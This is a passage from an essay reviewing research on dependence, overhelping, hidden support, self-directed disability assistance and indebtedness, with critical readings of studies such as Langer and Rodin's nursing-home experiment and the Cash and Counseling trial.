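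Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test*, ran a more careful experiment with 40 rats. Some earned 980 food pellets by pressing a bar. Each of these rats had a partner in the next box that received a pellet whenever the worker earned one. A third group found the whole day's pellets waiting in a cup, and a fourth got extra food in its home cage. Then all the rats had to learn to turn left and right alternately in a maze. The table shows how many attempts they needed on average before getting five turns right in a row:

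| How the rats had got their food | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Earned it | 41.2 |
| Extra food at home | 52.9 |
| All at once, at the start of each session | 58.6 |
| At moments another rat determined | 65.2 |

The rats whose food had depended on a partner learned more slowly than those that had earned their food or been fed at home. They ran through the maze just as fast, so they were not lazy in the ordinary sense. They did not differ reliably from the rats that had received all their food at once, though Job suggests that this group had also experienced some lack of control, which may have narrowed the gap. Still, a recipient with a regular income is more like the rats fed all at once than those whose pellets came unpredictably.

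Job cites other experiments in which rats given free food later learned more slowly, no differently or faster. Experiments with people are even harder to interpret, because researchers usually tell participants both when they are right and when they are wrong, so a participant may be working for praise or to avoid criticism. This evidence does little to support a confident claim that free goods make recipients passive.

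Animals will sometimes work for food even when the same food is free. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, found that pigeons pecked a disk for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets with a free supply beside them. He concluded that producing food can be rewarding in itself. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* lists similar findings in wolves, monkeys, pigs and grizzly bears. In 1970 Devendra Singh reported that children also tended to prefer pressing a bar for marbles to getting them for nothing.

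This preference is far from universal. In an attempt to repeat the finding, only 3 of 25 hungry rats showed it, and the rest increasingly preferred the free food as the days went by. Cats also preferred free food in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021). Pet dogs were willing to work for food but did not prefer to, according to *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*.

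Researchers also disagree about why animals work for food they could get free. One theory, which *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* describes, is that success at a task is rewarding because it increases the animal's sense of control. Another is that animals are learning where to find food if the free supply stops, which would explain why they do this less when they are hungry and need to eat before they explore. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* adds play and relief from boredom as possible reasons, but only the theory about control has much to do with self-respect.

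People may also have to learn to like effort. *The pleasure of effort* describes experiments in which participants rewarded for effort, regardless of their score, were later more willing to take on demanding tasks. If liking effort is learned, recipients who have never gained anything by trying might not choose to work even when they have the opportunity.

When an interviewer asked the behavioural psychologist Ellen Reese whether the animal findings had implications for social safety nets, she called it "a terrible mistake" to take over tasks that people could manage on their own (*Ellen P. Reese*). She was thinking partly of an injured bird she had kept, which she believed would have been happier shelling its own peanuts. But the animals in these experiments chose to work while free food was available. The findings therefore support keeping the supply secure and adding opportunities to work.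 They give no reason to make the supply depend on work.

### Plants and visitors in nursing homes

In the 1970s, researchers began to test how having control affects people who depend on daily care. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that some of the frailty in nursing homes came from living in a "virtually decision-free environment" (*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, 1976). They studied residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut.

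On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves and could decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. Each could choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for residents' happiness. Each resident there also got a plant, but the nurses watered it, and staff told residents which night they would see the film.

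Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved, while 71% of the second-floor residents had become more debilitated. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) calls the study a staple of introductory psychology courses and presents the result as a gain in longevity.

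That reading is much too strong. Even without any real effect, a difference in deaths at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Rodin and Langer first reported a far smaller probability and corrected it in 1978. The calculation also treats the residents as independent cases, although the researchers randomly assigned only two floors. A kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on one floor could have produced the same pattern. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records ratings for 45 residents, with 51% missing.

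The study also had no floor where the administrator gave no speech. The second-floor speech, which told old people that others would take care of everything, may have harmed them. If so, ordinary care would have been better than the comparison suggests. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* has a similar weakness, although it did measure self-esteem. Fourteen residents heard a message about control and got real chances to exercise it, while another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group then reported higher self-esteem and felt more competent than the second.

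Richard Schulz's experiment, also published in 1976, separated control from something that usually comes with it. He arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home over about two months and divided 40 residents into four groups:

| Group | Visits |
|---|---|
| Control | Residents decided when the student came and for how long |
| Prediction | Residents had no say, but knew when the student would come |
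| Surprise | The student came without warning |
| None | No visits |

Residents who controlled the visits were healthier, more active and happier by the end than those who got surprise visits or none. But residents who only knew when to expect the student did just as well. Having something to look forward to may have helped them, and a home can offer that with a reliable timetable.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed these residents over the next years and published the results in 1978. Those who had controlled or predicted the visits had declined sharply since the visits ended and were now worse off than the others, who had stayed much the same. Losing company cannot fully explain this, because the surprise group had lost its visitors too. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the first two groups had come to expect some order and influence in their lives, and that the end of the study took both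 away.

Each group had only about ten people at the start, and fewer after several years, so both the early benefit and the later decline are uncertain. But the possible harm is serious enough to affect how a designer runs trials. A three-month pilot that lets residents run their own day, followed by a return to the old routine, could leave them worse off than no pilot. Langer and Rodin's residents could keep making decisions after the researchers left, which may be why Rodin and Langer saw no such decline.

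Choosing a film night also gives people very little control. Disabled people who hire and instruct their own assistants have formal authority over their care, and these trials cannot show how valuable that authority is.

### When dependence gets a response

Margret Baltes, a psychologist who worked in the United States and Germany, studied minute-to-minute interactions in nursing homes. Her observers sat with residents and recorded what they did and how the people nearby responded. When a resident waited for someone to dress her, staff usually came and dressed her, but when she dressed herself, they usually did nothing. Baltes called these two patterns the dependency-support script and the independence-ignore script.

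To identify a script, the researchers compared how often staff did something straight after a particular act with how often they did it in general. Suppose staff help with dressing in 10% of all the moments recorded, but in 60% of the moments just after a resident has held out her arms and waited. Waiting evidently brings help. If staff offer praise or encouragement in 2% of all moments, and also in 2% of those just after she does up a button, then buttoning brings her nothing. (These percentages are invented.)

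Baltes pointed out that this is almost the opposite of learned helplessness. Nothing Seligman and Maier's dogs did made a difference, whereas Baltes's residents could reliably get a response by behaving dependently. A manager who mistook their passivity for helplessness might give them more choices without changing the staff habits that kept them passive.

Observation alone cannot show whether help causes dependence. Staff may help some people at once because they know those people can't manage, and ignore independent people because they don't need help. Baltes, Eva-Maria Neumann and Susan Zank published a training trial in 1994 that gives better evidence. They taught care staff to notice and encourage what residents could do, then compared them with staff who had not had the training. The trained staff supported independence more often, and the residents in their care began to do more for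 themselves, so at least some of the earlier dependence had been unnecessary.

Staff have understandable reasons for helping people with tasks they could do themselves. Dressing an old woman takes a few minutes, while waiting for her to dress herself may take twenty, and a relative who sees her struggling with a sleeve may complain. A manager who wants carers to hold back has to give them more time and explain the policy to families.

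In *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996), Baltes argued that dependence can serve a person's own purposes, and she did not conclude that residents should do as much as possible for themselves. In a home where staff rarely stop to talk, letting an aide help with a bath may be the surest way to get ten minutes of company. A man with a weak heart who cares about walking in the garden, but not about putting on his own shoes, may have enough breath left for the walk if someone else puts them on.

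Carers should ask what the person wants to save their strength for, and should offer company whether or not the person needs help. If an aide sits down to chat after a resident has dressed herself, the resident has one less reason to wait for help. Counting the tasks that residents perform unaided would not show whether carers do these things, since a home could score very well by making an exhausted man put on his own shoes.

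### Help that lowers performance

In an experiment published in 1982, Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested directly whether too much help can make people less able. They had 72 nursing-home residents do a simple jigsaw puzzle. Over several practice sessions, staff physically helped some residents and only encouraged others, while a third group had no practice. When all the residents tried the puzzle again alone, the encouraged group did better than before and the helped group did worse. These two groups had practiced for the same amount of time, but the helped residents had done less of the puzzle themselves.

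The harm could have come from lost practice, or from the suggestion that the people being helped could not manage. Practising later in the day could make up for the lost practice, but it would not undo that suggestion if the carer still took over every morning.

Young children react similarly. For *Children persist less when adults take over* (2021), Julia Leonard and colleagues gave four- and five-year-olds a hard puzzle. Children gave up sooner on the next task if an adult had solved the puzzle for them than if the adult had taught them or left them alone. The adult took over once, for a minute or two, and the researchers measured the effect straight afterwards. A carer who takes over every morning might do more damage, or the person being cared for might get used to it and keep her determination for other things. Researchers have since looked for the same loss of persistence in people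 helped by AI.

Overhelping, or doing for people what they can do for themselves, also changes how others see the recipient. Daniel Gilbert and David Silvera showed in 1996 that people sometimes give a rival unnecessary help so that onlookers will credit the help for the rival's success. A carer can produce the same result without that motive. Visitors who see an aide cutting up a man's food will probably assume he can't use a knife, and he may notice that they do.

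A person who receives care cannot easily object to how it is given. In a study published in 2019, Katie Wang and colleagues found that people thought less well of a disabled person who challenged patronising help than of one who went along with it. A carer therefore cannot take silence as evidence that her help was welcome. She can make refusal easier by asking "Shall I do this, or will you?" before she cuts up someone's food.

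### Couples before the bar examination

Even people who need all the help they get may dislike being reminded that they need it. *Invisible support and adjustment to stress* (Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler, 2000) examined whether help does more good when recipients don't notice it. The study followed 68 couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. Every day for about a month, the examinee recorded in a diary whether their partner had given them emotional support, and the partner separately recorded whether they had given any.

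Examinees tended to feel more depressed after days when they reported receiving support. They did best when their partner reported giving support that they did not report receiving, which Bolger and colleagues called invisible support. It includes help the recipient never learns of, such as a partner turning away visitors during revision, and help the recipient sees but does not think of as help, such as a partner cooking dinner without being asked.

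The main difficulty with such diaries is that distress attracts help. In the following invented example, a partner is much more likely to help on bad days, and help always reduces distress by one point:

| Kind of day | Days with help | Distress with help | Days without help | Distress without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| Good | 20 | 1 | 80 | 2 |
| All days | 100 | 4.2 | 100 | 2.8 |

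Comparing all the days would suggest that help made people feel 1.4 points worse, although it made them feel better every time. Bolger and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for how the examinee had felt the day before. They could not remove it, because a practice paper that went badly in the afternoon might lead to both tears and sympathy by the evening. In 2006, Gwendolyn Seidman, Patrick Shrout and Bolger used computer simulations to see how strong such hidden influences would need to be to explain the harm entirely, and concluded that influences that strong were unlikely.

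Another problem is that support counted as invisible whenever a partner recorded giving it and the examinee did not record receiving it. A contented examinee may forget help that an anxious one would write down, and some partners may report help they never gave. Partners may also help so much on the worst days that the examinee cannot miss it. Each of these would make unnoticed support look better than it is.

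### Advice that seems meant for someone else

Bolger and David Amarel avoided these problems with experiments published in 2007. Female students learned that they would soon have to give a speech, and waited with another student who secretly worked for the researchers. In the visible condition, this student offered the participant advice or reassurance. In the invisible condition, she gave the same sort of help indirectly, for instance by asking the experimenter a question whose answer was useful to both.

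Visible support did not reduce participants' distress and sometimes increased it, while invisible support reduced it. Bolger and Amarel attributed this difference largely to the fact that advice from a fellow student suggested that the participant was not coping, whereas an overheard answer did not. This agrees with the threat-to-self-esteem model, in which unrequested help from a similar person is especially threatening.

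If help hurts because of the judgement it implies, a helper may be able to avoid implying it without hiding the help, for example by saying "You'll be fine, but here is what worked for me." The experiments also involved only one speech and a few minutes of waiting with a stranger, so they give little guidance on long-term care, such as that of a husband who has helped his wife to the toilet for six years.

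Later research on couples suggests that visible support is sometimes better. In a 2013 study, Yuthika Girme, Nickola Overall and Jeffry Simpson filmed 61 couples discussing personal goals. Visible emotional support helped people who were upset during the discussion, but had drawbacks for people who were not. Invisible support did not change how people felt straight afterwards, but those who received more of it made more progress with their goals over the next year. Someone who is upset presumably needs to know that her partner cares, and may already feel that she isn't coping, so she learns little new about herself from open sympathy.

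In a 2009 diary study of couples by Natalya Maisel and Shelly Gable, support, visible or not, did good when it was responsive, meaning that the recipient felt understood and valued. Marci Gleason and colleagues found in 2008 that on days when people received support, they felt closer to their partners but were in a worse mood. A designer who hid all help to protect recipients' mood might therefore deprive them of evidence that anybody cared.

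All of these studies measured mood, distress or progress towards goals. If an examinee feels less depressed because she has not noticed her husband's help, she may have kept her confidence that she can manage, which is part of what Rawls meant by self-respect. But some of that confidence rests on the mistaken belief that she is managing without his help.

### The objection to hidden help

Suppose a son secretly pays half of his mother's heating bill. She is proud of managing on her pension, and she would probably score higher on a self-respect questionnaire than if he had handed her the money. She also thinks she can afford to lend her neighbour £200, which she can't. She has had no chance to tell her son that she would rather wear a second jumper, or that he should spend the money on his children. If he falls ill and the payments stop, her bill will double and she won't know why.

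People cannot consent to help they don't know about, or refuse it, correct it or complain about it. This is a serious threat to their sense of equal standing. The son has decided for his mother what she can bear to know, which is how people usually treat children. By Margalit's account of humiliation, the mother has reason to feel insulted even if she never finds out. If she does, she may wonder what else he has been managing for her and how many of her successes were her own.

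An institution has even less excuse than a son for hiding its help, because nobody can check help that recipients don't know they are getting. A care home that secretly steered residents' choices for their own good could as easily do it for the staff's convenience.

Much of the benefit of unnoticed help may be available without secrecy. Some of Bolger's invisible support was in plain sight, but recipients did not think of it as help. A man in a wheelchair can use a ramp at the main entrance without asking for help or drawing attention to himself. A carer can put a woman's clothes within reach before she wakes, and can tell her the truth if she asks. The son's payments do depend on secrecy, since he has to lie if his mother asks why her bill is so low.

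Recipients can also consent in advance to unannounced help. A man whose memory is failing might tell his daughter that she may check his bills and correct small errors without telling him each time, as long as she tells him about anything over £50 and he can look at a list of her corrections whenever he likes. Agreeing to this reminds him once that he needs help, instead of every week. He still knows roughly what she does and can stop it. They will need to revisit the arrangement as his memory gets worse, because his permission protects him much less once he can no longer remember or withdraw it.

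Bodily care can rarely go unnoticed, since people know when they are being lifted out of bed. The carer can still avoid remarking on how heavy the work is, talk about the news instead of the lifting, and let the person say when they are ready.

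## Deciding who directs the care

A woman who tells her carer when to lift her controls one moment of her care, but somebody else may have decided who the carer is, what time the carer comes, and whether she can go out afterwards. Since the 1960s, disabled campaigners have demanded the authority to make all of these decisions. They argue that independence means controlling the help they get rather than doing without it.

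On this view, a man who can't lift a spoon is independent if his assistant feeds him what he wants when he wants it. He is more independent than a man who can feed himself but whose care home decides what he eats and when.

### From Berkeley to the United Nations

The independent-living movement began in Berkeley, as Berg notes in a dissertation on Swedish assistance. Ed Roberts, whom polio had paralysed from the neck down, enrolled at the University of California there in 1962. He lived in the campus hospital, where he and other disabled students began to hire and direct their own attendants. In 1972 members of this group founded the Center for Independent Living, which disabled people ran.

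In Britain, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) argued in *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1975) that society disables people with impairments by isolating and excluding them. It considered poverty only one symptom of this, so higher benefits alone would not end the exclusion. But its *Aims and Policy Statement* did call for financial, medical and technical help from the state so that members could live "where and how we choose with full control over our lives".

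Adolf Ratzka caught polio in Germany in 1961 and spent five years in hospital because there were no assistance services or accessible flats. In *Independent Living for People with Disabilities* (2007), he contrasts this with his life in Stockholm, where he had the same disability but lived with his wife and daughter and travelled with paid assistants. *The user cooperative model in personal assistance* describes the cooperative he founded there, which became the model for Sweden's 1994 reform. The reform gave people a right to assistance that follows them wherever they go.

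Article 19 of the UN disability convention, adopted in 2006, recognises disabled people's right to choose where and with whom they live. It lists personal assistance among the services they should have access to.

### How self-directed assistance works

In self-directed assistance, the recipient hires, instructs and dismisses the helpers or controls the budget. In a talk on the Independent Living Institute's website, Ratzka lists the decisions: who works for him, on what tasks, when, where and how.

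Cash and Counseling, an American programme for people on Medicaid, shows how the parts fit together. Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being*, describe how it worked in three states. In Arkansas, an assessor first decided how many hours of care a person needed. The state then calculated the budget:

monthly allowance = hours in the care plan × $8 × discount

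The discount factor averaged 0.86 because agencies usually delivered fewer hours than planned. A woman assessed as needing 45 hours a month would get about $310, close to the actual median of $313. The state had been paying agencies $12.36 an hour, and it used the difference between that rate and the allowance to fund advice and bookkeeping.

The woman wrote a plan for spending the money. She could hire workers or buy things that made her less reliant on them, such as a ramp or a washing machine. She recruited, trained and instructed her workers, and could dismiss them. A bookkeeping service usually held the money, paid the workers and handled their taxes. A counsellor gave advice and checked that she was safe. She could return to agency care at any time.

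If she couldn't manage all this or didn't want to, a relative or friend could act as her representative. Arkansas did not let a representative also be a paid worker, since he would have been supervising himself. Even people committed to self-direction often need such support. Ratzka says 40% of his cooperative's members need help with being a boss.

In England, a care provider can manage the money for a person's care while that person decides how to use it. But only 20% of local authorities offer this arrangement to adults with a learning disability, according to *Co-production of research derived actionable resources* (Dunning, Tarling and Croot, 2024).

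People with profound intellectual disabilities may be able to direct only small parts of their care, and only through carers who know them well. Kúld, Frielink and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages and disadvantages of self-determination support strategies*, asked 10 relatives and 13 professionals about ways of supporting these people's decisions. The participants agreed that the benefits included mutual trust and learning from each other. None of the participants had profound disabilities, so the study shows only how carers saw these benefits.

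### The American experiment

Between 1998 and 2002, 5,581 adults in Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida volunteered for Cash and Counseling. Researchers randomly assigned them either to the offer of an allowance or to ordinary agency care, and nine months later interviewed 4,751 of them or someone answering for them. In each pair of percentages below, the first is for people offered the allowance and the second for people in agency care:

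| Group | Offered the allowance and receiving it | Very satisfied with how they spend their lives | Unmet need for help with washing, dressing etc. | Paid carer was rude or disrespectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, under 65 | 77% | 43 / 23 | 26 / 41 | 11 / 30 |
| New Jersey, under 65 | 61% | 38 / 21 | 46 / 55 | 19 / 30 |
| Florida, under 60 | 54% | 64 / 50 | 27 / 34 | 17 / 18 |
| Arkansas, 65 and over | 72% | 56 / 37 | 36 / 37 | 12 / 16 |
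| New Jersey, 65 and over | 61% | 47 / 25 | 44 / 58 | 15 / 20 |
| Florida, 60 and over | 39% | 36 / 28 | 43 / 47 | 16 / 20 |

The gaps of five points or fewer are not statistically significant, but the gains in satisfaction with life are large. The allowance's effect on people who got it was larger still, because the researchers counted everyone assigned to be offered it, including those who were not receiving it. If the offer changed nothing for the 39% of younger people in New Jersey who were not receiving the money, it raised the share of very satisfied people among the rest by about 27 points.

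Carlson and colleagues found no injury or health problem that was significantly more common among people offered the allowance, though critics had feared that untrained workers would injure people. A few problems were less common. In New Jersey, 19% of younger people offered the allowance had fallen in the past month, compared with 28% of those in agency care. In Florida, slightly fewer of the younger people offered the allowance were still living at home (96.9%, compared with 99.0% of the others), but with so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

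Some of the benefit may have come from getting a carer at all. Arkansas was short of care workers, and only 68% of the younger people in its agency group had any paid care, compared with 95% of those offered the allowance. But both groups averaged 23 hours of paid care in two weeks, and those offered the allowance got less unpaid help, so more care cannot explain why they were happier.

The answers could be biased in other ways. People who had wanted the allowance but didn't get it may have exaggerated their complaints. The researchers also sensibly didn't ask paid carers who were answering for a recipient to rate the care, but this removed more people from the allowance group than from the other group. In Arkansas, the reduction in unmet need was not significant among recipients for whom someone else answered.

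### Older people in the English trial

*Evaluation of the Individual Budgets Pilot Programme* (Glendinning, Challis and colleagues, 2008) compared two randomly assigned groups in England: 510 people whose local authorities offered them an individual budget, and 449 who got ordinary services. Six months later, 48% of those offered a budget felt in control of their daily lives, compared with 41% of those who got ordinary services.

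Older people did not share in this gain (42% against 43%), and those offered a budget had worse psychological well-being. On a standard distress questionnaire, 45% of them scored above the threshold for being at risk of ill health, compared with 29% of those with ordinary services.

However, relatives or others had answered for many of them. Among older people who answered for themselves, the figures were 36% and 31%, a difference that could be due to chance. Glendinning and colleagues could not tell whether the relatives had noticed real distress in frailer people or were worried themselves. Also, only 45% of all the people who accepted a budget had a support plan in place after six months, so the trial may have measured the stress of arranging a budget more than the experience of using one.

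Interviews with budget holders suggest why older people might have found the budgets stressful. Some wanted nothing to change and had accepted a budget because a social worker suggested it. Others worried about overspending or filling in a form wrongly. One said of keeping records and receipts, "I've done that all my life and don't want to start that again." A smaller number, often with experience of handling money or an accountant in the family, enjoyed being in charge.

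The harm did not extend to participants in general. *Individualized funding interventions to improve health and social care outcomes*, a 2019 systematic review, gives average distress scores of 13.83 for all participants who were offered a budget and 13.80 for those who were not.

### Later evaluations

England later tried similar budgets for health care. *Debating personal health budgets* describes an evaluation of just over 2,000 people, in which budget holders reported higher care-related quality of life. Only some areas assigned people at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the earlier trials. *Using Individual Service Funds (ISFs) to Improve Access to Self‐Directed Support*, a 2025 review about adults with intellectual disabilities, cites research from several countries that links self-direction to more control, lower staff turnover and better quality of life.

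Results from Australia, which introduced individual disability funding region by region, are less encouraging. Ma, Badji and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of a personalised disability reform on people with disability*, compared 736 carers and recipients in areas that already had the scheme with 318 in areas that did not yet have it. They found no short-term effect on the use of formal services. Their sample included people who did not qualify for the scheme and whose old services may have lost funding, so losses for some could have offset gains for others. Because the comparison tests the whole reform, it provides little evidence on whether directing one's own care is good for the people who do it.

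### What goes wrong

Paperwork can stop people from getting the allowance. Florida expected people to contact a counsellor themselves, and some counsellors thought they should keep their distance once the spending plan was ready. Many older people there feared being left on their own, and only 39% of those offered the allowance were receiving it at nine months. Arkansas told its counsellors to get people started within 45 days. A designer who wants frail people to have control should copy Arkansas and have staff make the first call.

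Control over a budget is also worth less when the budget is small. In the English trial, support for older people cost about £228 a week, compared with £359 for people with learning disabilities, and older people seemed less likely to spend their budgets on leisure. Someone who can afford only washing and dressing can choose who washes her, but can't pay someone to take her to church. *Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs* (Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) drew on 76 case studies of Cash and Counseling participants and found that they still had unmet needs related to their health and surroundings, and that their family carers needed relief.

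Many people choose to hire relatives. Among older people in Arkansas who employed someone with the allowance, 79% employed a relative, usually a son or daughter. Paying a daughter recognises work she may have been doing unpaid, and may make her mother feel less of a burden. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, a 2022 review, reports less strain among family carers in the programme. But a mother would find it hard to dismiss her daughter for being late, and a family quarrel may now threaten the daughter's income.

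When the assistant is not a relative, the difficulty is that the recipient employs someone they physically depend on. A man may not want to criticise the person who will lift him out of the bath that evening. The assistant may resent constant instructions about things she does well. According to *Meeting the demographic challenges ahead*, workers in self-directed programmes report no more stress than agency workers and at least as much satisfaction. Many of these workers are relatives of the people they care for, so the finding may not apply to unrelated assistants.

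### Choosing, instructing and dismissing

Neither trial shows which power does the most good, because recipients got all of them at once, along with more flexible money. In the American trial, younger people in Arkansas were much less likely to say that a paid carer had failed to come as scheduled (8%, against 29%). This could be because they chose reliable carers, or because the carers knew they might lose their jobs.

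Recipients' control over how they were helped seems to have changed less than one would expect. Between 26% and 40% of people offered the allowance said that paid carers gave them help they didn't want, and this was not significantly less common than in agency care in any of the six groups. Being the employer evidently does not prevent overhelping, perhaps because relatives who become paid carers keep helping as they did before, like a daughter who has always cut up her father's food.

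The power to dismiss a carer may be of little use to someone who has no replacement. Several people in the English interviews feared that falling out with a carer would mean having to dismiss her, facing threats of legal action and then managing without anyone. An agency would send somebody else the same day, so the right to refuse an agency carer might be more useful to them than the right to sack an employee.

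A home-care agency could test the powers separately by randomly deciding whether each client may choose between carers, whether the client's written instructions are binding, and whether the client may refuse to have a carer back. Making the three decisions independently would produce eight combinations, and every client would contribute evidence on all three powers. The agency would still handle payroll and find replacements, so the results would not reflect the burden of that work.

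### Satisfaction and self-respect

The Independent Living Institute names self-respect among the aims of its work, but neither trial measured it. People may be more satisfied simply because their carer arrives on time. The fall in rudeness toward younger people in Arkansas and New Jersey is more direct evidence about equal standing. In England, 80% of people offered a budget said their care workers always treated them with respect, barely more than the 77% of people with ordinary services who said so.

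The English researchers asked one question close to Rawls's idea of having a life worth pursuing. Of the people who accepted a budget, 47% said their view of what they could achieve had changed "a lot" as a result. The figure was 55% for younger physically disabled people and 33% for older people. This question had no comparison group, and raised hopes may fade, particularly if the budget proves too small. Still, the answers suggest that control over care can affect people's aims as well as their comfort.

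Self-direction also leaves somebody else to decide what help a person needs. A woman who directs her assistants must still convince an assessor that she needs them, and may have to describe herself at her most helpless to do so. Ratzka (2012), in *The Independent Living movement paved the way*, uses the phrase "benign oppression" in discussing social policy made by officials who know little about the lives it affects. *The national evaluation of the Indvidual Budget Programme* reports that few people in the English trial understood how the authorities had calculated their budgets. An authority could at least show each person the calculation and let them challenge it.

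## Letting recipients give something back

A woman who employs her own assistant owes him nothing more once she has paid his wages, but if her daughter looks after her for free, she may feel permanently indebted. Whoever designs a system of aid or care can affect this feeling by deciding what recipients may give in return, and to whom.

### Owing a return

Indebtedness often comes with gratitude but is a different feeling. Chan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, describe gratitude as a positive emotion that depends on the helper's goodwill. They define indebtedness, following the psychologist Martin Greenberg, as a feeling of obligation to repay. A man can feel obliged to a colleague without being grateful, for example if the colleague did him a favour only in order to ask for a bigger one.

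Greenberg thought that the size of the debt depends on both people:

indebtedness = (a × benefit to the recipient) + (b × cost to the helper)

He expected a, the weight on the recipient's benefit, to be larger than b, the weight on what the helper gives up, because recipients notice their own benefit most. Suppose a neighbour drives an old man to hospital. In invented units, the lift is worth 10 to the man, and the neighbour gives up 5 to provide it. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the debt is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the neighbour was going there anyway and gives up nothing, the debt is still 6.

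People dislike owing others and try to end the debt, according to Greenberg. An old man who is given a lift, for example, can return the favour or decide that the lift wasn't worth much. If he can't return the favour, belittling it is easier, so a recipient who seems ungrateful may feel the debt keenly.

The French sociologist Marcel Mauss described the same pressure in whole societies. In *The Gift* (1925), he argued that custom often obliges people to give gifts, accept them and give something in return. Those who accept a gift but can't reciprocate sink below the giver in status, and Mauss thought charity wounds its recipients for this reason. If he was right, a gift that recipients can't reciprocate threatens their sense of equal standing even when the giver is kind.

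People are less willing to ask for help when they expect to be unable to repay it. In a 1971 experiment by Greenberg and S. P. Shapiro, people who needed help with a task were less willing to ask a partner for it if they did not expect a chance to help him later. Nadler and colleagues reported in 1985 that the chance to repay mattered mainly to people with high self-esteem. In the 1976 experiment, people with high self-esteem had also been the most threatened by help from someone similar to them.

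Recipients may prefer being asked to repay aid to being told that they owe nothing. In *Obligation, Donor Resources, And Reactions To Aid In Three Cultures*, Gergen, Ellsworth and colleagues (1975) had people in the United States, Sweden and Japan play a gambling game. When a player was running out of chips, another player sent some. This donor asked for the same number back, asked for more, or said the recipient need not return anything. Recipients generally thought best of the donor who asked for an equal return.

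A giver who asks for an equal return treats the recipient as someone who can pay their way, which only works if they can. A claimant with no prospect of earning would probably feel worse about a loan than about a gift. If the giver overestimated what recipients could afford, they would owe money they couldn't repay as well as feel indebted.

Kind motives don't remove the sense of debt either. Chan and colleagues had 759 American students read about someone doing them a favour for kind, selfish or unstated reasons. Their average answers, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

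| Helper's motive | Gratitude | Indebtedness |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 6.59 | 5.09 |
| Unstated | 6.14 | 5.09 |
| Selfish | 5.48 | 5.09 |

The students thought a kind helper expected much less in return than a selfish one (3.65 versus 5.89), yet they were more inclined to repay the kind one. They only imagined the favour, but the result is unusually solid for this field because the study repeated a 2006 experiment with a far larger sample, and the researchers set their analysis in advance.

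Charities should also be careful about asking recipients to write thank-you letters. *The proximal experience of gratitude* found in three studies that exercises meant to make people feel grateful also made them feel more indebted. The indebtedness was mild and often came with pleasant feelings, but a recipient who has to write a thank-you letter every month is regularly reminded of what they owe.

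### Guilt and obligation

*The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness* (Gao, Jolly and colleagues, 2024) divides indebtedness into guilt, the feeling of having burdened the helper, and obligation, the pressure to repay someone who seems to expect it. Of 1,619 Chinese students asked where their own feelings of indebtedness came from, 92% mentioned guilt at burdening the helper and 39% mentioned pressure from a helper with ulterior motives. Students who remembered refusing help tended to say they would have felt more guilt and obligation, and less gratitude, if they had accepted.

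An experiment with another 108 students tested whether the helper's motives cause these feelings. Each student faced 20 seconds of moderately painful electric shocks. Strangers, who were really a computer program, could spend part of their 20 yuan (about $2.70) to shorten the pain. The student then decided how much of their own 25 yuan to give the stranger. The researchers told the students that some strangers knew the student could repay them and that others believed repayment was impossible.

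When a stranger offering help believed that students could not repay it, the students felt less obligation but more guilt and gratitude, and slightly more indebted overall. They refused the help 30% of the time in this case, compared with 37% when the stranger knew they could repay.

Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning with a formula for how much the recipient thinks the helper cares:

perceived care = (amount spent − κ × return the helper expects) ÷ amount the helper had

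Here κ (kappa) is how much suspicion of the helper's motives reduces perceived care, and it varies from person to person. Suppose a stranger spends 10 of their 20 yuan to help. If the stranger expects nothing back, perceived care is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If the stranger expects the 10 yuan back and κ is 0.4, perceived care is (10 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.3. In the model, guilt and gratitude grow with perceived care, while obligation grows with the expected return.

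The researchers also scanned the brains of 53 students during the game. Perceived care and expected return were associated with activity in different regions, and those linked to expected return are regions people use to work out what others intend. This supports the distinction, but the brain patterns only weakly predicted the students' judgements, and a designer can learn more from what the students said and did.

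All these students could repay a stranger within seconds. Someone who needs to be washed every morning may have nothing comparable to offer, and the helper is often a wife or son whose tiredness they can see.

### Feeling like a burden

Self-perceived burden is a dependent person's distress at the strain they think they put on their carers. Researchers usually measure it with the ten-item Self-Perceived Burden Scale (Cousineau and colleagues, 2003), which covers physical, emotional and financial strain. Patients answer each item from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), so totals run from 10 to 50. In *A study of the mediating effect of self-perceived burden*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) count scores of 20 to 29 as mild, 30 to 39 as moderate and 40 or more as severe. A patient who answers "sometimes" (3) to five items and "never" to the rest scores 20, the lowest score that counts as mild.

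Among 229 disabled hospital patients in China, Tang and colleagues found an average score of 23.6 for feeling like a burden. Patients with higher scores also reported more damage to their dignity (a correlation of 0.46). Part of this correlation comes from overlap between the questionnaires, because the dignity inventory includes a question about feeling like a burden to others.

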